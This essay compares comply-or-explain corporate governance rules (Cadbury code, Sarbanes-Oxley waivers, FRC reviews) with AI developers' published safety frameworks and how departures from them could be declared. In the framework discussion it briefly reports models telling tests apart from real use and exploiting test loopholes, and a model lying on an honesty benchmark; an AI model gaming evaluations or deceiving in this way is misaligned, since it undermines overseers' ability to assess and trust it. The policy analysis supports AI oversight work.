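# Comply-or-Explain Rules as a Precedent for Departing from AI Safety Policies

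## What comply-or-explain means and what AI safety frameworks promise

Comply-or-explain is a form of regulation in which a company either follows a published recommendation or publishes its reasons for not following it. It began in the United Kingdom in 1992 as a rule about how companies listed on the London Stock Exchange run their boards, and has since spread to every member state of the European Union and dozens of other countries. The law requires the disclosure, but the company decides whether to follow the recommendation, and it is mostly shareholders who judge its reasons.

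Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have been publishing safety frameworks, which share some features with comply-or-explain rules. In these frameworks, a developer sets out how it will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Sooner or later a developer will miss one of its commitments or want to rewrite it, and outsiders will ask why. Thirty years of corporate practice offer some evidence about how useful published explanations are. No published study appears to apply this evidence to AI, so any lesson for AI developers is an inference, and differences between the two settings could make it wrong.

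### The Cadbury Report and a rule about chairs

The idea comes from the Cadbury Report, written by the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance (1992), chaired by Adrian Cadbury. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up the committee in May 1991 because they thought the public had too little confidence in company accounts and auditors. Scandals at the bank BCCI and in Robert Maxwell's business empire then kept the subject in the news. The committee wrote a Code of Best Practice about three pages long. It recommended that every listed company state in its annual report whether it complied with the code, and identify and give reasons for any area where it did not. Boards did not have to comment on each item they followed.

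One of the committee's recommendations was that the chair, who runs the board, and the chief executive, who runs the business, should in principle be different people. Someone who holds both jobs leads the body that is supposed to supervise them. Where one person did hold both, the committee wanted a strong independent element on the board.

Under Provision 9 of the current version, the FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), the chair should also be independent on appointment. Provision 10 lists circumstances that count against independence, including employment by the company in the last five years, a material business relationship with it in the last three, close family ties to its directors or senior employees, and more than nine years on the board.

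Suppose a retailer wants to appoint a chair who was its finance director until three years ago and so fails the employment test. The retailer can look for someone else, or make the appointment and publish its reasons. The FRC wants those reasons to cover the background, rationale and effect of the company's choice, with a date for returning to the provision if the departure is temporary. The retailer might write that it is halfway through a refinancing the candidate designed, that another director will lead the board when it reviews decisions from the candidate's time as finance director, and that it will appoint an independent chair within two years. According to the FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026), Provision 9 has one of the highest departure rates in the regulator's annual samples, and companies' explanations are often vague.

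Companies may explain instead of complying only with the code's provisions. The code also contains broader principles, which every company is supposed to apply. Under Principle F, the chair leads the board and should show objective judgement throughout their time in the post. The retailer can depart from Provision 9 if it explains why, but it cannot do the same with Principle F, so it still has to describe how a former finance director will judge the company's finances objectively. *Principles of corporate governance*, a chapter of the later Hampel Report, distinguishes between asking how far a company complies with a detailed guideline and asking how it applies a principle in practice. Anyone judging an explanation can therefore assess the alternative arrangement against the principle, instead of asking only whether the reasons sound sensible.

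### Why a code and not a law

The Cadbury committee argued against legislation because it thought a statute would set a minimum standard, and boards would be more likely to follow its letter than its spirit. A code could describe best practice instead, because a company that could not yet follow part of it (the committee had smaller companies in mind) could explain why. The committee also expected shareholders to press companies to adopt the code, doing some of what a regulator would otherwise have to do.

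The committee warned that legislation would probably follow if companies did not back the code. It saw some merit in having the code come first, since a later law would be better targeted if it enforced what companies had already shown to be workable.

There is some evidence that this approach worked. In the foreword to the FRC's *Comply or Explain* (2012), a collection of essays for the code's twentieth anniversary, the FRC's then chairman Sarah Hogg wrote that companies still commonly combined the roles of chairman and chief executive in 1992 and that this had since become highly unusual. UK companies also had audit committees long before an EU directive dealt with them, and under a stricter standard of independence than European law was able to require. Hogg was defending the FRC's own code, and it is hard to say how much of the change the code caused without a comparable country that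 had no code. Her examples are still decent evidence that a voluntary recommendation can change behaviour, but they are much weaker evidence about explanations, because the companies in them were complying.

In the same collection, Marco Becht, a professor of corporate governance, argued that having to explain embarrasses companies into conforming, which threatens useful variety. Becht proposed dropping "comply" and requiring only "explain", with proper standards for the explanation. The FRC has not gone that far, but it concedes that some stakeholders have turned the code into a compliance exercise, and it maintains that an explanation is evidence of better governance than box-ticking. One can therefore believe that comply-or-explain succeeds in getting companies to comply and still be quite unsure whether the "explain" half works.

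### The duty to disclose

Compliance with the code is voluntary, but UK listing rules require listed companies to report on it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) publishes these rules, which have statutory authority under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Under the FCA's *UKLR 6.6 Annual financial report*, a listed company must explain how it has applied the code's principles in a way that lets shareholders evaluate what it did. It must also state whether it complied with all relevant provisions throughout the accounting period. If it did not, it must name the provisions it did not comply with, give its reasons and, for continuing requirements, state the period of non-compliance.

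Under comply-or-explain, a retailer that appoints its former finance director as chair and publishes its reasons breaks no rule. If it makes the same appointment but reports full compliance, it breaks a listing rule. The Cadbury committee expected that the sanctions for this could include a published statement of censure.

The listing rule sets no standard for how good the reasons must be. It requires auditors to review the compliance statement before publication, but only the parts about Provision 6 and Provisions 24 to 29, which deal with whistleblowing, audit, risk and internal control. So the auditors need not review what the retailer writes about its chair under Provision 9.

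The EU adopted the same approach in *Directive 2006/46/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), which obliged companies with securities on a regulated market to include a corporate governance statement in their annual reports. Each company has to identify its code, list the parts it departs from and give its reasons. A company that applies none of its code has to explain that too. The directive contains no code of its own. The UK government (2009) wrote in an explanatory memorandum that company law differs so much between member states that a single European code would have had to allow many options or confine itself to abstract principles.

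The duty is now set out in Article 20 of the European Union's *Directive 2013/34/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), which remains in force. The auditor must check that the company has listed its departures and given reasons for them, but does not have to judge whether the reasons are good.

According to Becht in the FRC collection, every EU member state and more than 60 other countries had copied or adapted the Cadbury code by 2012, with the United States as the notable exception. Becht was less impressed by the resulting company statements. A large company with unusual governance might need over a hundred pages, while a company that complied with everything, or with nothing, might need only one sentence.

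### Four links in a chain

Published reasons produce accountability only if someone writes a code, a company reports honestly against it, someone with power over the company reads its reasons, and poor reasons have consequences.

In the retailer's case, the FRC wrote Provision 9, and the retailer cannot edit it. The retailer's board has to notice and admit that its new chair fails one of the tests in Provision 10. Its shareholders then read the explanation, or pay an adviser to. They have power because they elect the directors, and under the current code every director should stand for re-election each year. The consequence is a vote against the chair, or the prospect of one. Even a losing vote has some force. When 20 per cent or more of votes go against the board's recommendation, the company should, under Provision 4, announce how it will find out why and publish an update within six months.

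The legal duty covers only the company's report. What happens after publication depends on investors, who may hold shares in hundreds of other companies and can often sell the ones that trouble them. The Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance acknowledged this. It looked to institutions in particular because they already owned the majority of shares in quoted companies. It described the compliance statement as a ready-made agenda for their dealings with boards and said it was "up to them to put it to good use."

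The links also depend on each other. If no shareholder reads the retailer's explanation, a careful account of the refinancing takes more work to write than boilerplate but has the same effect. Boilerplate here means an explanation so general that another company could use it unchanged.

### What a safety framework contains

An AI safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. METR, an organisation that studies and tests such models, introduced the concept in 2023, and a company first piloted one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025.

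A typical framework starts from a few ways a model could lead to disaster. The most common are helping someone build a biological weapon, helping attackers break into computer systems, and speeding up AI research. For each one, the developer sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for specified safeguards. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, for example, one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

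The developer then tests its models against the thresholds, usually before release and often during training and after release. Most frameworks commit the developer to drawing out the model's full abilities in these tests, since a test that missed some of them would make the model look safer than it is.

If a model reaches a threshold, the developer has to put safeguards in place. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's controls. Others restrict who may use the released model and what it will help them do.

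The developer can then release the model if its safeguards are good enough. Otherwise, it should withhold the model and, in the most serious cases, stop developing it. The version of OpenAI's framework that METR quotes has two levels. A "High" capability calls for adequate safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one also calls for them during development, whatever the plans for release.

AI safety frameworks vary in what they contain. By METR's count, all twelve describe safeguards for released models and include terms for updating the framework itself, but only nine contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting a release, and eight contain conditions for halting development.

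At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more had joined by December 2025. Each company still writes its own thresholds and safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes most AI risk management as voluntary, although a few jurisdictions, including California, have begun to turn parts of it into law. The Cadbury committee foresaw roughly the same move from voluntary code to law if companies neglected its code, but the AI laws are arriving within two or three years of the first voluntary texts.

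Compliance with a framework is also harder to check than compliance with Provision 9. Anyone with access to the retailer's old annual reports can see that its chair used to be its finance director. But the evidence on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold usually comes from the developer's own tests. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become more difficult because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer could therefore break its own framework without knowing it.

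### Departure, revision and reinterpretation

A company that writes its own rule has options that the retailer lacks. Suppose a developer's framework promises that, before releasing a model that crosses the biological-weapons threshold, it will give an outside team four weeks to attack the finished safeguards. A competitor is about to launch, and the developer wants to release its model after two weeks of testing.

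The developer can release after two weeks and leave the text unchanged. That is a departure, meaning conduct that does not comply with a rule still in force, whether or not the developer admits it.

The developer can instead revise the rule by changing "four weeks" to "two weeks" on Monday, and then release on Tuesday. The release counts as compliance because it follows the revised rule.

It might instead keep the text, release after two weeks, and argue that the two weeks the outside team spent with an early prototype in the spring always counted towards the four weeks. That would be a reinterpretation, a claim that the rule, properly read, never required what others thought it did.

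In all three cases the outside team gets two weeks with the finished safeguards, so the risk to the public is the same, but outsiders can see different things. After a departure, the old text is still there, and anyone who learns the dates can compare the two weeks given with the four promised. After a revision, they need a copy of the earlier version and a reason to look for it. After a reinterpretation, they have to argue with the company about the meaning of a sentence it wrote.

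The Cadbury committee designed comply-or-explain for departures. The retailer cannot revise Provision 9, because only the FRC can do that. It has a little room to reinterpret the provision, since its board might decide that a former finance director is independent. But under Provision 10, a board that considers a non-executive director independent despite one of the listed circumstances should clearly explain why. A developer can revise or reinterpret its own framework without such limits, unless the framework or a law imposes them. The corporate record therefore applies most directly to departures that a developer admits to, and less directly to revisions.

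AI also changes faster than corporate governance. The UK's 2018 code stood until its 2024 revision. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025 alone. Over about the same year, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably finish grew from under ten minutes of human work to about half an hour, and agents have gone far beyond that since. Some companies will revise their frameworks in an honest attempt to keep up, which makes it harder to spot revisions made for other reasons.

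| | Corporate governance codes | AI safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule | A body outside the company (in the UK, the FRC) | The developer that must follow it |
| Who bears the harm | Mainly shareholders, then employees and creditors | Potentially anyone, including people who never use the model |
| Who reads the reasons | Shareholders, who can vote directors out | Researchers, journalists, officials and customers, most of whom have no vote |
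| How fast the subject changes | Slowly, with years between revisions | Within months, for both the models and the frameworks |

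## Writing a rule that a departure can be measured against

A company can depart only from a rule that requires something definite. The departure by the retailer with a former finance director as chair is easy to identify because the FRC's independence tests include numerical limits that the retailer did not set. An AI developer usually writes its own rule, and even without bad intentions, it can write one so vague that nobody could show the developer had broken it.

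The United States has tried requiring companies to disclose departures from rules they wrote themselves, and the results were poor.

### Ethics codes under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after frauds at Enron and other companies. Enron's board had let senior executives take lucrative stakes in the entities that the company used to move assets and liabilities off its books. In response, Section 406 of the Act requires a company to disclose whether it has a code of ethics for its senior financial officers and, if not, why (statutory text on govinfo). The company must also immediately disclose any change to the code or waiver of it.

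The duty to have a code or explain why there isn't one is a small comply-or-explain rule. The duty to disclose changes and waivers goes further than the Cadbury committee's scheme, because it covers revisions to the code as well as departures from it that the company approves. If a company revises its code and then signs a deal that the old version prohibited, it must still disclose the revision.

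But each company writes its own code. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, extended the duty to chief executives. Its rule, *(Item 406) Code of ethics*, calls for written standards "reasonably designed to deter wrongdoing" and to promote, among other things, the ethical handling of conflicts of interest. The rule does not list any transactions that a code must forbid.

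In *Placebo Ethics* (2010), Rodrigues and Stegemoller examined how section 406 worked at 200 randomly selected firms and found only one disclosed waiver in five years. Because other disclosure rules overlapped with section 406, they could check whether this reflected good behavior or unreported conflicts. They found 33 apparent violations, where a conflict should have produced a waiver notice but had not. In another 70 instances, the company had complied with the law by weakening its code until it no longer prohibited Enron-style conflicts, so a regulator looking only for violations would have missed them.

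Rodrigues and Stegemoller also collected all 36 waivers that companies filed with the SEC in the six years after the Act. The stock market generally did not react to the waivers, which they took as a sign that companies used waivers to disclose harmless things and disclosed troubling ones more covertly, if at all. In *From Loyalty to Conflict*, Rodrigues suggested that the duty to report waivers might itself encourage companies to weaken their codes, since a weaker code leaves fewer waivers to report.

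Donald Langevoort, a law professor at Georgetown University, agrees in *Placebo Statutes?* (2010) that section 406 achieved little, but he is less inclined to blame companies' lawyers or the SEC. He explains that the SEC defined a waiver as the approval of a "material departure" from the code, or a failure to act on one that an executive officer knew about. If a code lets an executive do business with the company as long as independent directors find the deal fair, then directors who approve a deal have arguably followed the code, and the company has nothing to disclose. A committee of the American Bar Association asked the SEC to confirm this reading in the rule. The SEC stayed silent, and Langevoort suspects that the reading then spread quickly among securities lawyers. At least one company wrote into its code that an approval is not a waiver. Enron's code had an approval process, so on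 this reading even the deals that prompted section 406 might not have had to be disclosed.

This is a successful reinterpretation in the sense used earlier. Because one word in the disclosure rule was unclear, no company had to admit a departure or revise its code after the fact.

Langevoort also disputed that a sound ethics code prohibits every conflict of interest. State corporate law normally allows deals that involve a conflict if the executive discloses them and disinterested directors find them fair. If Langevoort is right, some of the 70 codes counted as watered-down were ordinary, and the figure partly reflects a view about what a code should forbid. This objection does not affect the finding that companies disclosed almost nothing.

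Later evidence gives the disclosure rule slightly more support. *A thematic analysis of code of ethics disclosures in SEC 8‐K*, by Cullinan, Holowczak and colleagues, covers all 2,121 filings about code changes and waivers from 2004 to 2020. It also found no significant effect on share prices, but trading volume and volatility did react, so some investors were probably reading the filings. Over time, companies filed fewer of them, and most came to be routine updates and clarifications.

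Rodrigues and Stegemoller proposed replacing the waiver notice with a duty to immediately disclose any transaction between a company and its chief executive, chief financial officer or chief accounting officer, whatever the company's ethics code allowed. Because the transaction itself would trigger the duty, a company could not escape it by writing a weak code. Similarly, an AI developer could publish, for every major release, how many days an outside team had with the finished safeguards, even if its framework promised no particular number.

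The analogy has limits. Hardly anyone chooses a supplier or an employer for its ethics code, whereas a developer can win customers, recruits and some political goodwill with an ambitious safety framework. Companies under section 406 mostly lacked this reason to write strong rules. But a strong AI rule can also cost far more to follow, because it may delay a product while competitors sell theirs.

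### Two documents at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish two frameworks, one voluntary and one written for regulators. They do so partly because of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The act requires large developers to publish a framework, and *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that they can be fined for not following it.

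Anthropic has had a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. In December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the new law. It said the older policy would still reflect its view of best practice, even where that went beyond or differed from legal requirements. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that Anthropic wants to keep the policy focused on its most central measures instead of expanding it to cover every obligation.

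OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* calls OpenAI's existing Preparedness Framework "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, and says it applies the relevant parts of that document to specific regulatory obligations. It also notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the laws' thresholds for computing power.

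These are reasonable grounds for having two documents. A legislature may choose definitions that a developer thinks are wrong, and a developer may set itself harder goals in a document where it can't be fined for missing them. But the two documents also differ in substance. The table compares the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy with the documents the two companies wrote for regulators.

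| | Voluntary policy | Document for regulators |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: how much harm counts | "the death or grave injury of thousands of people", or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion" in damage or losses from one incident |
| OpenAI: what a dangerous capability leads to | Adequate safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development too at "Critical" | "appropriate safety mitigations", and no deployment if remaining risks "exceed acceptable risk levels" |
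| Anthropic: how much harm counts | Harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | The specific thresholds in laws such as SB 53 |
| Anthropic: what a dangerous capability leads to | For basic chemical and biological weapons: "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections" | A "tiered system" for evaluating capabilities and an explanation of Anthropic's "approach to mitigations" |

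(ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards that includes filters against dangerous requests and extra security for model weights.)

The regulatory document is stronger in some respects. OpenAI's covers incidents far smaller than those its voluntary policy defines as severe, and it describes three tiers of capability in fairly concrete terms. For example, a model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat.

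OpenAI's tier tables list capabilities and examples but no safeguards. Once a model reaches a tier, OpenAI commits to reducing the risk to an acceptable level, and it decides what is acceptable. If it released a third-tier model with safeguards it considered sufficient, a critic could call the decision reckless but would struggle to show that OpenAI had broken its framework.

Gallagher wrote *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. Gallagher describes Anthropic's arrangement as a dual-track system, with a detailed policy that is not legally binding and a vague one that is. In Gallagher's view, Anthropic's compliance framework attaches no binding mitigations to its risk tiers, and an auditor would probably find that the company had followed it because Anthropic designed it to be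 easy to comply with.

The claim about design is Gallagher's inference, and Anthropic's stated reasons fit the same facts. Whatever the motive, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers cannot abandon their safety practices quietly, then kept its most detailed commitments in a document the law does not cover. The contrast between the two tracks has since narrowed because version 3.0 of the voluntary policy dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause on its own.

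Gallagher cites the policy writer Dean Ball's counterargument that SB 53 is better for not prescribing standards, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good ones. Gallagher largely accepts this but doubts that the companies should write the standards instead. In US accounting, a specialist nonprofit writes the standards, the SEC oversees it, and nobody expects a company to draft the rules for its own audit. The FRC has a similar role in UK corporate governance.

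### What twelve frameworks commit developers to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on the wording of these frameworks. The researchers, from SaferAI, drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They scored twelve developers' frameworks, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, marking "we may consider" lower than "we will". They judged only the text, not what the companies did in practice.

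The median overall score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would reach 54 per cent.

The low median is weak evidence of bad faith. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and accept that a young field will fall short of industries with decades of practice. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third. The 54 per cent figure is harder for developers to dismiss because it is based only on commitments that at least one of them has already published. But a quarter of the best scores came from outside the five leading developers, and companies with less advanced models may find it easier to publish bold promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

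The gap was largest for governance, which includes audits, board oversight and named risk officers. The combined best practices would score 75 per cent there, against a median of 20. For analysing and evaluating risk, even the combined best reached only 39 per cent. Other industries have long known how to write an audit commitment, but perhaps nobody yet knows how to write a good numerical limit on the risk from an AI model. So a developer has less excuse for being vague about who signs off a release than about how much risk is tolerable.

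Much of the vagueness comes from hedging phrases. Stelling and colleagues found "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as serious as pausing development. All twelve developers scored below 25 per cent on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, for example, described a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research "substantially", and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Version 3.0 -instead uses "historical rates" as the comparison. Under the older wording, outsiders could at least argue about whether the rate had doubled.

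Some thresholds also depend on what competitors do. Meta's applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. A rival's release could therefore put a Meta model back below the threshold even though the model hasn't changed.

Developers reasonably want flexibility because they are writing rules for abilities that do not exist yet. Comply-or-explain provides it differently, by keeping the provision firm and requiring the company to explain each exception. A developer that writes "may" into its rule has allowed the exception in advance, so it never has to explain one.

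The American evidence is better read as a warning that developers may weaken the wording of their frameworks now that breaking one can cost them money. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored are not themselves a repeat of section 406. They date from before SB 53 took effect, so developers cannot have been watering them down in response to fines already in force.

### An outside code in the European Union

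The EU's arrangement is closer to the UK's. The AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice sets out one way to meet those duties. According to Kodama and Chen, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety and security chapter, but Meta has declined to sign.

Under Article 55 of the Act, a developer that does not adhere to the Code must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the European Commission to assess. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the measures the developer has taken with those in the Code. It also warns that the developer may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the EU's AI Office will know less about how it complies.

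This resembles comply-or-explain, except that UK shareholders may judge a company's reasons however they like, while a developer outside the Code has to show that its alternative satisfies the law. The developer must show this to a public authority with legal powers. Kodama and Chen, writing in January 2026, expected the authority to begin enforcing these duties that August. The public may learn less, since neither the Article nor the guideline that Kodama and Chen quote requires the developer to publish its gap analysis.

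An outside code helps even when nobody departs from it, because every framework can be compared against the same standard. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares the Code's measures with several developers' frameworks. METR (2025) has published a template framework, drawn mainly from the Code, that anyone may reuse.

The Code still contains soft wording. Under Measure 5.1, signatories promise "appropriate" mitigations that keep risks "acceptable", which is about as loose as anything in OpenAI's document. Signatories also still write their own frameworks, so they set some of the rules they are measured against. Other parts are much firmer. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights. The Code also recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before release, which is the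 four weeks that the hypothetical developer promised its outside team. If that developer cut its promise to two weeks, critics could still compare the new period with the Code's twenty days, which the developer did not set.

### Who, what, when and what would show a breach

Four tests would catch most of these problems while a rule is still a draft. The rule should state who must act, what they must do and by when, and its drafters should be able to describe an observation that would show a breach. If they cannot, they have probably written a statement of intent. These tests are inferred from the cases above, and no study has shown that frameworks which pass them lead to safer decisions.

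Some existing commitments are specific enough that a departure would be easy to identify. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic committed to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, which anyone can check from the publication dates. The same document openly describes the goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap as "not hard commitments".

A case that Gallagher describes shows how a rule can fail by being vague about what triggers it. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released an updated reasoning mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. Google told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations applied, and later that it had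 run additional ones. Most people would call the increase in score material, but the framework gives no figure for what counts as material.

xAI did publish a figure. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. The company replied that the threshold did not apply to a model built for coding. The number made the problem visible within days, but xAI had not said which models the rule covered, and that left room for a reinterpretation.

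A rule can also use numbers and still let its author decide whether its conditions are met. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. These conditions are far more definite than "historical rates", but Anthropic decides whether either one holds, largely from information that only it has.

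The hypothetical developer's promise of four weeks with the finished safeguards also needs revision. A better version might read: "Before any customer can use a model that has crossed the biological-weapons threshold, the head of safeguards will give an outside team twenty working days with the exact safeguards we intend to release. On release day we will publish the team's name and the dates of its access." Time with an early prototype clearly would not count. A missing notice would show a breach, as would dates spanning fewer than twenty working days or a statement from the team that it had tested something else.

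The weak point is now the threshold, because the developer still decides whether its model has crossed it. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. Still, staff are in an awkward position when their company controls the trigger for a strict rule. The developer could instead apply the twenty days to every major release, since outsiders can see when one happens. This would slow its releases, and it would pay for some testing that turned out to be unnecessary.

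## Finding and declaring a departure

A company owes an explanation only once it admits a departure. The hypothetical developer promised an outside team four weeks with its finished safeguards and gave it two. It could publish its reasons, or release the model, say nothing and wait to see whether anyone asked. UK listed companies cannot stay silent as easily. A listing rule requires them to state whether they complied with the whole code, though many have stated this incorrectly.

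### Claims of full compliance

Each year the FRC reads the annual reports of about 100 companies and compares what they claim with what they disclose elsewhere in the same document. In the FRC's *Corporate Governance Review 2020*, 58 of the 100 companies claimed full compliance. Provision 38, which caused the most trouble, calls for executive directors' pension contributions, as a share of salary, to be in line with those of the workforce. Paying 25 per cent of salary into a chief executive's pension when the staff get 10 per cent is therefore a departure. Of those 58 companies, 43 reported no departure from Provision 38 even though they either had directors' pensions that were out of line and no plan to align them, or gave too little detail to tell.

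Some of those 43 may have complied but reported it badly. But the FRC wrote in its *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2022) that most of the 58 had failed to disclose at least one departure.

Companies then became more candid about pensions. In the FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2021), 43 per cent of companies with unaligned pensions declared the departure, up from 16 per cent a year earlier. In the FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2023), 36 of the 47 companies that should have declared it did so (77 per cent). The FRC's public criticism of companies over this provision probably helped. Admitting the departure had also become easier, since 31 of the 36 could add that they had already fixed the problem or would do so in 2023.

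Some companies also made false claims of compliance with the rule that a chair should not stay in the post more than nine years after joining the board. The FRC cited a finding by the accounting firm Grant Thornton that 48 companies had a chair who had passed nine years, and only 31 of them declared it. In guidance from February 2021, the FRC described a company that had not acknowledged this departure even though its chair had been on the board for more than 20 years.

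A board is unlikely to lose count of 20 years, but other cases look more like carelessness or wishful reading. Of the 11 companies that failed to declare a pension departure in 2023, seven explained that one executive director's pension was in line with the workforce's, and all 11 gave a date for full alignment. They had published the relevant facts without calling them a departure. Under Provision 41, the description of the pay committee's work should cover seven things, and the FRC found companies that left some out and still claimed compliance.

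Companies also have a motive to overstate their compliance. Flockhart (2026), in *Corporate Reporting*, a note for the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, mentions a past concern that some investors favour full compliance over an approach suited to the company. A company is safer claiming full compliance if investors penalise those that admit a departure and nobody checks the claim.

A count of declared departures therefore depends on both how often companies depart and how often they admit it. This makes the FRC's totals, each from a new sample of about 100 companies, hard to interpret.

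| Year of review | Companies declaring any departure | Companies declaring a pension departure |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 42 | 11 |
| 2021 | 64 | 27 |
| 2022 | 73 | 30 |
| 2023 | 63 | 36 |
| 2024 | 28 | – |
| 2025 | 25 | 3 |
| 2026 | 39 | – |

The FRC welcomed the rise to 73 and linked it to greater openness, though the figure alone could suggest worsening governance. Pensions probably explain much of the later fall, because most companies had aligned them by then. However, the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) gives no count of undeclared departures, so it is unclear how many of the 75 companies that declared no departures had made none. The increase to 39 in the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) is just as hard to interpret, because that was the first review under the 2024 code and, with samples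 this small, some of the change could be chance.

People who quote compliance rates often overlook this problem. Grant Thornton's *FTSE 350 Boards Embrace Governance as Compliance Levels Climb* reported that 69 per cent of 216 large companies claimed full compliance in 2025, up from 65 per cent, and described this as stronger adherence to the code. But the figure counts claims, and the same method would have credited 58 of the FRC's companies with full compliance in 2020, most of them wrongly.

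### What auditors and courts check

UK auditors provide a partial check, since they only have to review the statements about Provision 6 and Provisions 24 to 29. Those provisions don't cover the chair's tenure or directors' pensions, although a start date and a pension rate are among the easiest facts in an annual report to verify.

Companies have also made false claims of compliance with provisions on the auditors' list. In 2021 the FRC found undeclared departures from at least ten provisions besides the one on pensions, and three of them (24, 26 and 28) are on the list. The FRC did not report what those companies' auditors had done, so this is only weak evidence that auditors' reviews miss undeclared departures.

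Philip Shrives, an accounting professor at Northumbria University who had studied companies' explanations since 2004, complained in Board Agenda in about 2015 that the auditor's statement seemed to be boilerplate and covered just nine provisions. He also asked whether the FRC was prepared to question companies that falsely claim compliance. The FRC has criticised such companies as a group, but it did not name the company with the 20-year chair, although it named Admiral and Smurfit Kappa as examples of good explanations. In 2020 and 2021 it expected to gain stronger powers by becoming a new regulator, the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority, but in November 2026 it was still publishing its reviews as the FRC.

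Germany goes further and attaches legal consequences to a false declaration. Under section 161 of the Stock Corporation Act, the management board and supervisory board of a listed company must declare every year that the company has followed the recommendations of the German code and will continue to follow them. They must list any exceptions and give reasons. Because the declaration also covers the future, the boards must correct it if they change their minds during the year about which recommendations to follow.

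In February 2009, the Federal Court of Justice ruled on an incorrect declaration of compliance by Deutsche Bank. The code recommended that a supervisory board tell shareholders about its members' conflicts of interest, but the bank's board had not reported a conflict connected with lawsuits by the media owner Leo Kirch. The court held that shareholders could challenge the annual votes approving the directors' conduct, known as "discharge" resolutions. In a second ruling that September, it limited such challenges to errors that would matter to a reasonable shareholder. In 2018 it refused to invalidate the election of supervisory board members because of a false declaration.

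The penalty is modest. Losing a discharge vote is embarrassing, but it doesn't remove a director or compensate anyone, and a shareholder has to be willing to sue. Still, the penalty gives directors a reason to check the declaration before they sign it, while the British system gives them only a weak one.

California's SB 53 forbids large AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. But it does not require an annual declaration like the German one. A developer that keeps quiet about a departure has made no false statement about compliance, though it may have broken its duty to follow the framework.

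### How to declare a departure

The FRC wants the compliance statement to name each provision the company departed from, and to either give the explanation there or say where it is. It objects to formulas such as "other than where expressly stated below", because the reader then has to search the whole report and guess which passages describe departures. A company should also declare a departure that it has already corrected. For example, if a director resigns unexpectedly and leaves the board short of independent members for three months, that period still counts as a departure.

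An AI developer could do the same with every major release. It might write: "For this release we kept every commitment in our framework of 3 March except the one on outside testing. The outside team had ten working days with the final safeguards instead of twenty. Our reasons are on page 12." This would take a few minutes to write, but someone would first have to check each commitment in the framework, and that check is perhaps the main benefit.

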